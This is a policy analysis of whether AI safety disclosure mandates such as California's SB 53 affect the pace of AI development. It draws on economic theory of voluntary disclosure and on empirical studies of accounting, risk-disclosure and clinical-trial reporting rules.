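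Abiri extends Bradford's argument to AI. He rejects what he calls the "low drag" assumption, the belief that safety oversight necessarily slows developers so much that a country must give it up to compete. But two of his own examples show that regulation can burden companies. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. In China, a conduct rule requiring a security assessment before release delayed Baidu's ERNIE-Bot by about six months. Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do, a more cautious claim than his general statement that regulation and innovation need not conflict.

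### Supporters of AI disclosure laws

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue more often that disclosure adds little burden than that it speeds up development. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of SB 53 as putting into law what major companies already claim to do. CSIS similarly found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding failed. If a developer already publishes a safety framework, requiring it to publish one adds little work and little new information that could speed anyone up.

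Some free-market advocates also support this approach. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. His argument is about which kind of regulation to choose. A developer that must describe its safety tests can change them as its models improve, whereas a statute that specified the tests might force it to keep running obsolete ones.

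The California report did not endorse any bill, but legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. Disclosure gives governments evidence while they decide. That evidence could protect the pace of development if it helps them avoid badly aimed restrictions, but it could also justify stricter ones.

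Some of the people behind these proposals now work for companies that the laws cover. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie study, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study, has joined OpenAI.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 and that, in June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws. This suggests that neither company expects disclosure duties to be ruinous. It is weaker evidence about smaller developers, since an established company may welcome a rule that it already follows and that its competitors would have to pay to meet. OpenAI also has reason to prefer one federal law to several state ones.

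Brookings expects some startups to benefit too. As customers and investors come to expect transparency reports, a startup that publishes one voluntarily may find it easier to win contracts or raise money. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses and be expensive to prepare. SB 53's redaction rules reduce the risk of revealing sensitive information, but a heavily redacted report would also be less informative to investors and other researchers.

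### Predictions that studies can test

If publication prevents duplicated effort, firms should drop an approach soon after a rival reports that it failed, and a larger share of the remaining projects should succeed. The number of successes across the industry should stay the same or rise, even if firms start fewer projects. Exempt firms can also learn from what covered firms publish, so industry totals are a better test than comparing the two groups.

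If disclosure makes funding cheaper, newly covered firms should attract more outside investment, especially those that investors previously knew little about, and some of that money should go into research. Proprietary costs should have the opposite effect, so studies of accounting rules can help show which effect is larger.

Greater trust should raise sales of products whose disclosures are reassuring and reduce sales of the others. If the Porter hypothesis holds, patents and new products should shift towards safer designs, perhaps after an early decline. A study that ends a year or two after a law takes effect could therefore record most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits.

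If this view is right, frontier AI developers would release models about as often as before and do more research on safeguards. The companies that already published frameworks and system cards would change the least.

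## The case that disclosure mandates are too weak to matter

Some critics expect that laws like SB 53 will not speed up or slow down AI development much. A disclosure mandate changes nothing if firms would have published the same information anyway, or if they can comply without revealing what they had withheld. These critics think both are largely true of frontier AI.

### Why silence should be bad news

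Economic theory gives a reason to expect firms to publish the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose three firms sell products of quality 1, 2 and 3. Buyers know these are the three qualities but not which firm has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all three firms stay silent, each gets the average, 2. The firm with quality 3 does better by publishing proof and charging 3. Buyers then know the two silent firms have qualities 1 and 2, so they offer each 1.5. The firm with quality 2 now gains by publishing as well, and buyers can work out that the last silent firm has quality 1.

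Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it can happen even with only one seller. If the label on a box of apples promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1979) likewise found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

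Grossman concluded that the government has no reason to require disclosure if disclosure is free. But he warned readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because it fails when disclosure is costly.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

Suppose publishing costs each of the three firms 0.6. The firm with quality 3 still publishes, because it keeps 2.4. The firm with quality 2 would keep only 1.4, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent, so it publishes nothing.

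This outcome depends on what buyers believe. If they assume that every silent firm has quality 1, the middle firm earns only 1 by staying silent, so it publishes. If publishing cost more than 1, the middle firm would stay silent whatever buyers believed. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves more generally that a disclosure cost rules out unravelling only if it exceeds the benefit of disclosing.

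Firms may withhold information because competitors could use it (a proprietary cost), rather than because preparing a document is expensive. Competition can keep firms silent even when disclosure is free. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, describes a model in which two competing firms both hide their quality because revealing it would intensify price competition.

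Unravelling also requires buyers to believe what firms publish. Grossman assumed that sellers cannot lie and that anyone can check their claims for free. Without those assumptions, the firm with quality 1 can claim to have quality 3, so buyers ignore all such claims and pay every firm 2. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A developer's general assurance that its model is safe is also too vague to check.

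Silence also hurts a firm less if the firm might not know its product's quality, a point that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to work by Dye in 1985. Suppose the three qualities are equally common and half of all firms have never tested their products. Firms whose tests show quality 2 or 3 publish the results. Three-quarters of the silent firms are then untested and have an average quality of 2, while the rest know their quality is 1. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay 1.75 for any silent firm's product. A firm with a bad test result therefore gains 0.75 by hiding it.

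A law that made firms publish their test results would end that advantage, but it would also give them a reason to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. SB 53 creates a similar incentive. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it conducts under its safety framework, but it also writes the framework and so decides which assessments to conduct.

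Readers may not be suspicious enough of silence either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experimental game in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI risk reports get little such feedback, because catastrophes are rare.

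Finally, a developer may not know how its audience will react. A high score on a hacking test could attract some customers but alarm regulators. Saying nothing can be the safest choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests.

Firms are withholding information for all these reasons, so a law that makes them reveal it could affect development. It could do so only if it requires more than they already publish and is specific enough that they cannot leave out the important parts.

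### What SB 53 adds to voluntary practice

The legislature acknowledged in its findings for SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA) that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

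Some voluntary promises closely resemble the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations of dangerous capabilities and its reasons for deploying a major model. OpenAI reserved the right to redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety, much as SB 53 allows.

The law can therefore affect the pace of development only through the difference between what developers publish now and what they would have published without it. If a developer already spent $1.8 million a year on these documents and the law raises that to $2 million, the law costs it $200,000 a year. Similarly, the law gives rivals only the information that the developer would otherwise have left out.

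Developers' practice in 2025 is an imperfect guide to what they would have done without the law. Some may have published frameworks that year because they expected legislation. Others might have published less in later years as competition increased. Suppose developers would have cut back from ten published evaluations per model to six, but a law keeps the number at ten. Comparing the years before and after the law would show no change, even though the law caused developers to publish four more evaluations per model.

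If SB 53 barely changed what developers publish, a study that finds no slowdown would provide little evidence about whether publishing safety information slows development. A stricter law could still have a large effect.

### A duty without a standard

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so each developer decides how strict its framework is.

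This is a central objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. If it discovered a serious risk in a model already in use, SB 53 itself would not require it to reduce that risk.

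The group nevertheless calls the law a good first step, and its main concern is that Congress might copy it. The group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed by then, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since brought its law closer to California's.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It rates the law on ten principles, using a four-level scale, and gives none the top rating. Security, transparency and cooperation are rated "partial", five principles including safety and accountability are "vague", and data stewardship and explainability are "absent".

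These ratings depend heavily on the choice of principles. SB 53 scores poorly on safety partly because it does not prohibit any deployments, and on accountability because it does not require audits. Legislators deliberately left out such conduct rules. The ratings show how far SB 53 is from a comprehensive safety law, but they do not measure whether its disclosure duties change what developers do.

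Both critiques are also about protecting the public rather than about the pace of development. Weak requirements make rivals less likely to copy a developer's methods or wait for its results, but they do not remove the fixed compliance cost.

### The size of the penalty

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million in response to opposition, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

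Suppose publishing an unfavourable test result would cost a developer $5 million in sales, and the attorney general has a 20% chance of discovering and penalising its omission. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $200,000, so the developer profits by leaving the result out. Even the original maximum of $10 million would have raised the expected penalty to only $2 million. The calculation omits legal fees, reputational damage and penalties for further violations, which together could matter more than a single fine.

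Grossman's work on warranties suggests another reason the limit matters. When buyers cannot check a product's quality, a seller can reassure them by promising to pay if it fails, which is expensive for anyone selling bad products. A safety framework works a little like a warranty, because a large developer can be fined for breaking it. But the fine for a violation cannot exceed $1 million, however much harm results, so a careless developer can afford to make the same promises as a careful one.

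### Three fallacies about transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. Critics could raise similar objections to SB 53, although the safety frameworks it requires contain different information.

The "specification gap" is a mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. For example, a general summary of training data does not tell people whether a developer used their personal information, because they would need a way to search the dataset. Under SB 53, outsiders who want to judge how dangerous a model is get summaries of the developer's assessments, which are not detailed enough to let them repeat the tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* calls this an "evidential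 inversion" because researchers in most of machine learning face stronger expectations to share evidence for more consequential claims, while in frontier AI safety the reverse is often true.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what authorities can check. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

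SB 53 is stronger than AB 2013 in that it names the attorney general as its enforcer. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Illinois's annual audit requirement, which is a conduct rule, should narrow this gap.

The "impact gap" arises when accurate disclosures fail to change behaviour as intended. Readers may not understand the information or may have no better product to switch to. Firms may also find an easy way to comply. After the United States required allergen labels to cover sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face penalties for over-reporting it than for omitting it.

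An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable risk to protect itself from accusations of concealment. Grossman argued in 1981 that sellers who fear lawsuits under a broad disclosure law will publish so much that buyers struggle to find what matters.

A badly designed mandate can still have strong effects. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that hospital report cards encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have worsened their scores. AI developers might likewise focus on the risks they have to report and neglect others, which would redirect safety research without necessarily changing its total amount.

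### Liability and comparison

Even if SB 53 produces little new information, it makes false information riskier to publish. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets the same maximum penalty for large developers that make false statements as for those that fail to publish. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

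In Grossman's theory, a ban on lying matters more than a duty to disclose, because the firm with quality 3 can separate itself from the others only if buyers believe its claim. If the threat of penalties makes developers' statements more credible, careful developers may have more reason to publish good results voluntarily. The ban could also have the opposite effect if lawyers advise developers to replace precise claims with vague ones that nobody can prove false. Either effect would come from the rule against deception, which is a conduct rule, rather than from the duty to publish.

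The list of required topics also helps readers compare developers and notice omissions. Grossman thought a disclosure law was most useful when buyers did not know what to ask, and SB 53 gives them ten topics to ask about. Beyond a list of topics, Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for all companies' disclosures. California has no common template, and each developer publishes on its own website, so comparisons still take considerable work.

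In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues addressed the charge of "transparency washing", the pursuit of transparency as a substitute for real change. They argued that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely than disclosure to a limited audience, because journalists, researchers, civil society groups and governments can all use the information. If those readers persuaded legislators to pass stricter rules, SB 53 could eventually affect the pace of development even if its own requirements had little effect.

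## Do firms innovate less when they must publish their accounts?

European accounting rules let researchers study the effect of publication almost in isolation, because limited companies must prepare full annual accounts whether or not outsiders see them. If the harm from revealing information to competitors discourages innovation, companies that must publish their accounts should innovate less than those that don't.

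Firms do appear to innovate less when they must publish their accounts, though mainly smaller firms. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, found that when more firms in an industry have to publish, fewer of them innovate and the average firm spends less on innovation. Total spending in the industry does not measurably change. The paper went through several versions before the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published it in 2025, and the estimates below come from the March 2025 revision.

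### How size exemptions create a test

A firm that must report in full publishes an income statement, detailed notes and a management report on its strategy, risks and research. A firm below its country's size limits can often publish only a shortened balance sheet with brief notes. Synergy Health Radeberg, a German health technology company, qualified for this exemption in 2012 and lost it in 2013. Its 2013 report discussed sales and profitability by business segment, as well as its investments, financing and future developments.

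Competitors do read published accounts. In a survey of European private firms that Breuer and colleagues cite, 48% said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts.

The EU caps the size at which a country may exempt firms from full reports, but countries can set lower limits. From 2008 to 2015, Austria's limits were €4.84 million in assets, €9.68 million in sales and 50 employees. France's limits until 2010 were €267,000, €534,000 and 10 employees, so France required full reports from many firms that Austria would have exempted.

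The same limits also affect some industries more than others. In this hypothetical example, country A exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and country B exempts those with fewer than 10:

| | Must report in A | Must report in B | Innovate in A | Innovate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering firms | 20% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Catering firms | 5% | 15% | 30% | 27.4% |

In engineering, the share of firms that must report is 40 percentage points higher in B than in A, and the share that innovate is 8 points lower. In catering, the share that must report is 10 points higher in B, and the share that innovate is 2.6 points lower. The gap in reporting is therefore 30 points larger in engineering than in catering, and the gap in innovation is 5.4 points larger. That is 1.8 points less innovation for every 10 points more reporting. This is difference-in-differences across places instead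 of over time.

Successful innovation could distort this comparison by making firms grow past the limits. To avoid this, Breuer and colleagues pool each industry's firms from across Europe and calculate what share of the pool would exceed each country's limits, instead of using the share of that country's firms that actually exceed them. Their measure depends only on the national limits and typical firm sizes in the industry.

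In some countries, the size limits for compulsory audits overlap with those for reporting, so part of the effect the test finds there could come from the audit requirement, which is a conduct rule, rather than from publication.

### Fewer innovators, but no measurable fall in total spending

The innovation data come from the Community Innovation Survey, which EU countries conduct using a common design. Breuer and colleagues used nine rounds from 2000 to 2018, covering up to 26 countries and firms with at least 10 employees. Firms answer confidentially, so those that want to hide their research from rivals have little reason to hide it in the survey.

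The survey counts a product or process as an innovation if it is new or significantly improved for the firm, even if a competitor had it first. By this definition, 38% of firms in the average industry innovate, while only about 6% apply for patents.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of requiring 10 percentage points more firms to report | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that innovate | −1.8 points | 1% level |
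| Average firm's innovation spending | −16% | 10% level |
| Industry's total innovation spending | No detectable change | None |
| Share with innovations new to their market | −0.9 points | 10% level |
| Share with innovations they developed themselves | −2.4 points | 1% level |
| Share that imitated or adapted others' innovations | No detectable change | None |

If reporting had no effect, a result significant at the 1% level would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence on the number of innovators is therefore stronger than the evidence on average spending. Self-developed innovations also fell, so the firms gave up more than trivial changes or copies of other firms' products.

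A decline of 1.8 percentage points is about 5% of the average share of innovating firms. Chicago Booth Review's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* (2022) gave the more widely known figure of 3%, which is also a percentage of the average share. That figure came from a draft, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2022), which used data up to 2014. The later version added two survey rounds, used a different company database and corrected its calculation of typical firm sizes. Breuer and colleagues do not say which change raised the estimate.

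In 2020, under the title *Mandated Financial Reporting and Corporate Innovation*, they wrote that spillovers within industries were too small to make up for the loss of innovators. By 2025, they considered the overall effect on innovation across the economy unclear.

Firms' spending can fall by a large average percentage while total spending stays about the same, because the average gives every firm equal weight. Suppose nine small firms spend €1 million each on innovation and one large firm spends €91 million. If each small firm cuts its spending by 20% and the large firm raises its spending by 2%, the average change is a fall of about 18%, but the total remains about €100 million.

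Breuer and colleagues found no detectable change in total research spending, but the coefficient and test statistic they report imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 15% to a rise of roughly 23%. The result is evidence against a collapse in research spending, but it is consistent with a moderate fall or rise.

Spillovers explain part of the difference between small and large firms. Firms appear to lose from their own disclosures but gain from those of other firms. Breuer and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in reporting in a firm's own industry reduced the share of innovators by 2.3 points, while the same increase in the industries it buys from and sells to raised the share by about 1.2 points.

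Large firms gained most. In industries with more reporting, firms with at least 250 employees spent significantly more on innovation in total, and the number of them that innovated was not significantly lower. The evidence that small firms lost ground in these industries is that fewer firms with under 50 employees innovated and the typical small firm spent less. The combined spending of these small firms did not fall significantly.

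The European rules may have caused this pattern. The largest firms must report in every country, so a lower size threshold forces more small firms to publish, and large firms can read those accounts without disclosing anything more themselves. A mandate that applied only to the largest firms, as most of SB 53's duties do, might instead shift innovation toward smaller firms.

### What happened when Germany enforced the rule

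Germany, like other EU countries, required limited companies to publish their accounts, but it barely enforced the rule before 2007, and only 5% to 10% complied. A reform then created a central electronic register and escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90%, and the accounts of more than 900,000 firms became public for the first time.

The reform did not apply to firms whose owners have unlimited liability for the firm's debts. Breuer and colleagues therefore compared local markets, each one industry in one county, by the share of firms that were limited companies before the reform. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the share of firms that innovated fell by about 1.3 percentage points more. Average and total spending on innovation also fell more in those markets.

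Before 2007, spending followed similar paths in markets with many limited companies and in those with few. It diverged in 2008, when most of the newly published accounts became available. This test comes closer to isolating the effect of publication than the comparison between countries, because the reform enforced an existing duty to publish.

The most obvious alternative explanation is the financial crisis, which began at almost the same time as the reform. It could have hurt limited companies more if banks were less willing to lend to them. Breuer and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole county or industry in a given year, and for firms' exposure to Commerzbank, a large German bank that got into difficulty. Neither control removed the effect. Firms in markets with more limited companies also reported fewer financing problems after the reform, whereas a credit squeeze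 should have caused more.

The decline in innovation was concentrated in markets with few firms, where many innovators stopped innovating altogether. Breuer and colleagues found no significant decline in markets with many firms. A company that is alone in a profitable niche has the most to hide and no local competitors whose accounts it could learn from.

Total spending fell in the German results but not in the European ones, possibly because the German comparison is between local markets and so leaves out gains elsewhere, such as a national competitor's expansion in another county.

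In the German data, firms in the affected markets also earned a smaller share of their sales from products new to the market, and fewer of them cut costs by improving their processes. This fits the proprietary-cost explanation. If firms had innovated less because they stopped duplicating one another's work, the remaining innovations should have been at least as profitable as before. The findings are weaker evidence against the value of publishing failed experiments, because accounts show whether a business makes money but seldom explain why a technology did not work.

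### Why patents can mislead

Breuer and colleagues found that fewer firms innovated, but found no significant change in the share of firms that patent or in the total number of patents. A researcher with only European patent data would therefore have missed most of the effect.

A VoxEU column explains that publishing accounts makes secrecy less effective, so firms patent more of the innovations they still produce. The number of patents can therefore stay the same even if firms produce fewer innovations.

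Suppose a firm that keeps an invention secret has a 20% chance that a rival will discover its market and take half the profit. Its expected loss is 10% of the profit. If it patents the invention, the rival will certainly find the market but can take only 5% of the profit. Patenting therefore saves the firm 5% of the profit on average, so a patent that costs €100,000 is worthwhile if the profit would be more than €2 million.

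Now a disclosure mandate raises the chance of discovery to 30%. The expected loss under secrecy rises to 15% of the profit, so a patent saves 10% of the profit and pays for itself on inventions worth more than €1 million. The firm starts patenting inventions worth between €1 million and €2 million. It files more patents, and their average value falls, but it has not invented more.

Azinovic-Yang, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the United States in *Strategic Patenting Under Financial Disclosure Mandates* (2025). They studied ASC 606, an accounting standard that requires public companies to break down their revenue in more detail, for example by product or region. After the standard was announced, affected companies filed more patents, and later patents cited those patents less often. The companies' research spending did not change significantly.

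Azinovic-Yang and colleagues looked at the announcement, so they could measure how firms prepared for disclosure before rivals had read anything. However, they counted a company as affected if it later reported revenue in much more detail. Managers had some choice about how much detail to give, so these companies may have differed from the others in ways that also influenced patenting.

Companies that had relied on trade secrets increased their patenting less than other companies did. Patents protect some inventions poorly, so a firm with such an invention may have no good substitute for secrecy. Such a firm can accept lower profits or do less research. A rise in patents therefore does not show that the firms most vulnerable to disclosure have found another way to protect themselves.

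The choice between averages and totals matters for patents too. In studies of EDGAR, the system that put US company filings online, Dambra and colleagues (2024) found that firms reduced innovation spending and patenting, while Chawla (2023) found that the total number of patents in an industry rose. Breuer and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right if most firms cut back while a few heavy patenters increased their patenting.

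### American rules on controls and risks

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting rules in the United States. According to Allen, Lewis-Western and Valentine (2022), whose work Breuer and colleagues discuss, it reduced innovation by young firms by diverting scarce resources to compliance, and it did not make those firms more transparent. The European rules left the cost of preparing accounts almost unchanged and let outsiders see more. Both sets of rules reduced innovation by vulnerable firms, but the American result reflects compliance costs, so it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing accounts.

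In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require listed companies to describe their main risks in a separate section of the annual report. Au and Tan, in *Does Mandatory Risk Disclosure Harm Corporate Innovation?*, studied 5,202 US firms from 1994 to 2010. After the rule took effect, the average firm spent $1.294 million less on research and development and obtained 0.371 fewer patents. Its patents also tended to build more on existing technology and less on new ideas.

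Au and Tan attribute the decline to more expensive financing rather than to competitors. A company can list the ways a research project might fail more easily than it can show how valuable a success would be. Investors therefore see more of the risk than of the potential gain and demand a higher return. Firms with little cash of their own reduced innovation most, which supports this explanation.

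The main weakness is that the rule applied to listed companies generally, leaving no exempt group for comparison, so other changes around 2005 could have caused some or all of the decline. Au and Tan (2020) tried to address this in an earlier draft, *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, by counting words about risk in annual reports. Firms that used more of these words innovated less, and this relationship became almost twice as strong after 2005. But a firm may write more about risk because its prospects have worsened, which would also give it a reason to cut research.

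Au and Tan's other test uses an exemption that the SEC introduced in 2008. They treated firms with revenue below $50 million as exempt and compared them with firms that had revenue between $50 million and $100 million. Research spending rose by about 1.6% among the smaller firms relative to the larger ones.

However, the SEC's *Smaller Reporting Company Regulatory Relief and Simplification* (2008) exempted companies mainly on the value of their publicly held shares, which had to be less than $75 million. The $50 million revenue test applied only if a company had no calculable value for those shares, and a listed company normally has one. Au and Tan lacked the share data, so they must have put some firms in the wrong group. They report similar results with a cutoff of $75 million in total market value, which is closer to the rule but includes shares held by insiders.

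Firms with $10 million in revenue may also have fared differently in the 2008 financial crisis than firms with $90 million. The study gives a plausible reason why risk disclosure could reduce research, but its dollar estimate is therefore much less reliable than the European evidence on the number of innovators.

The rule may also have helped firms describe their prospects. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that warnings about risk can legally protect a company that makes forward-looking statements. A company with that protection can tell investors more about what a project might earn.

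SB 53's safety frameworks are more like this risk section than like accounts, because they describe dangers and reveal little about profits. If they slowed development in the way Au and Tan propose, the first sign should be that developers find it harder or more expensive to raise money.

### Who gains from transparency

Other research links transparency to more innovation. Brown and Martinsson (2019), in *Does Transparency Stifle or Facilitate Innovation?*, found that greater country-level transparency increased innovation on balance. Breuer and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that transparency can make research cheaper to fund. Au and Tan cite a similar result from Li, Moshirian, Tian and Zhang (2017), who found that firms innovated more after adopting international accounting standards, which lowered their cost of capital.

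These findings are consistent with the European losses because firms differ in how much they need secrecy and outside money. Suppose publication lowers the annual cost of funding by one percentage point. A toolmaker that borrows €500,000 saves €5,000 a year, but if its accounts attract a competitor that takes €40,000 of its annual profit, it is €35,000 worse off. A drug developer that has raised €50 million saves €500,000, so it gains €460,000 even if it also loses €40,000 to competitors.

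The drug developer would probably publish voluntarily, so a mandate mainly changes what the toolmaker does. Breuer and colleagues make this point about European private firms, most of which get their money from owners and banks that can already see the accounts. In Germany, the reform eased financing problems, but not enough to offset the lost innovation. Studies of transparency in general also include firms that chose to disclose because they expected to benefit, so they should find better results than studies of mandates.

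The timing of disclosure also matters. Earlier studies described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Changes to Form 8-K Disclosure Rules Affect Corporate Innovation* (2023) found that more complete information can help innovation, partly by making managers less likely to lose their jobs over disappointing research. But having to report quickly can make managers focus on short-term results and invest too little in research.

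Some firms need both secrecy and a lot of outside money. A biotechnology company, for example, may have to fund years of research before it sells anything, and may not want competitors to know which treatments it is pursuing. If it must disclose a great deal to raise money on the stock market, it may stay private and do less research.

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 reduced this conflict in the United States. It let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue disclose less when going public and submit their draft documents to the SEC confidentially. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015) found that more companies went public afterward, especially in biotechnology. Less mandatory disclosure improved access to finance in this case, the opposite of what one would expect from the cost-of-capital argument.

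The Act also excused these companies from an outside audit of their internal controls and let them approach investors before filing publicly, so the increase in listings cannot be attributed to lighter disclosure alone. The increase also does not show whether the companies went on to develop more drugs.

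## Do drug developers stop, start or wait when trial results are published?

Disclosure of clinical trial results is a better test of how firms respond to one another's experiments than disclosure of accounts, because trial results show competitors whether a treatment works rather than whether a business is profitable. Drug developers abandoned more projects after the United States began requiring sponsors to post trial results in 2007, and their trials took longer after it extended the requirement in 2017. Part of the slowdown after 2017 appears to come from companies waiting for rivals' results. But researchers started more trials on the diseases where the 2017 rule led to the most disclosure, so the overall effect on drug development is uncertain.

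A drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 confirms this in up to 3,000. Only a quarter to a third of the drugs that enter Phase 2 go on to Phase 3, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company that could see its rivals' Phase 2 results would therefore learn mostly about failures.

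### What the three rules added

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few sponsors used it at first. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in a public database. The policy applied to trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005. It was not a law, so companies that did not want to publish could ignore it, but new registrations still rose from about 30 a week to about 220. Rivals could now learn that a trial existed and what it would measure, but registration did not reveal the results.

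The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) expanded the legal duty to register trials and added a duty to report their results, according to *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016). The duty to report results covered only products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, so if a drug failed and never reached the market, its sponsor could still keep the results private. For trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs, the share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 10% to 100%, according to *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*.

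The US health department (HHS) closed this gap with the Final Rule, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), which took effect on 18 January 2017. Sponsors can delay posting by up to two more years in some circumstances, and the law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, though agencies rarely impose them, according to *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026).

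| Rule | What sponsors must make public | Whose results it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' policy, 2004 | A registration entry, before the first patient enrols | None |
| FDAAA, 2007 | A registration entry within 21 days of the first enrolment, and summary results generally within a year of the last data on the main outcome | Approved products, after Phase 1 |
| Final Rule, 2017 | The same, plus the full protocol, the plan for statistical analysis and more detail on deaths and side effects | Approved and unapproved products, after Phase 1 |

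All three require publication but don't regulate how a company runs a trial or which drugs it may develop. This makes the effects of disclosure easier to separate from those of rules on conduct than under most laws in this field. The 2007 Act complicates this because its other provisions introduced new requirements for assessing drug safety.

### Abandoned projects after 2007

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. The researchers checked each year whether the company had suspended each project, which gave them 24,608 project-years of data. Companies suspended an average of 11% of projects a year. After the 2007 law, the yearly chance of suspension was 4.7 percentage points higher, allowing for differences between companies, diseases and projects.

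The financial crisis began at about the same time, so the law may not have caused all of this increase. To isolate the law's effect, Hsu and colleagues compared diseases that almost only companies study with diseases that universities and hospitals also study. Many academics had followed the editors' policy since 2004 because they wanted to publish. A company working on a disease that academics also studied could therefore already learn a good deal about others' trials, so the 2007 law should have given it less new information.

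In diseases where companies' share of projects was 20 percentage points higher, the suspension rate rose by about 0.5 percentage points more, or 4.9% of the average rate. This implies that suspensions rose 2.7 points more in a disease studied only by companies than in one studied only by academics. The 0.5-point estimate is better evidence than the 4.7-point increase, which is 43% of the average rate, because it comes from difference-in-differences. The number of new Phase 2 and Phase 3 projects also fell 6.5% more where companies' share was 20 points higher.

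The comparison depends on academics having revealed much more than companies before 2007. But the editors required academics only to register trials, and the results of those trials still reached the public mainly through journals. The number of recorded suspensions could also rise because suspensions are easier to observe in a more open industry. Hsu and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a project as suspended if nobody reported progress for four or five years, depending on its phase. They found similar results when they counted only announced suspensions.

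Companies also responded to one another differently after the law. Before it, a company was less likely to suspend a project after its rivals had suspended theirs, perhaps because it expected less competition. Afterward, companies tended to suspend more projects after their rivals did. The change was concentrated in companies with little recent success in moving drugs to the next phase, and they responded mainly to suspensions by more successful rivals. Companies new to a disease also cut back more than experienced ones. This pattern fits the idea that companies were learning from others who knew more.

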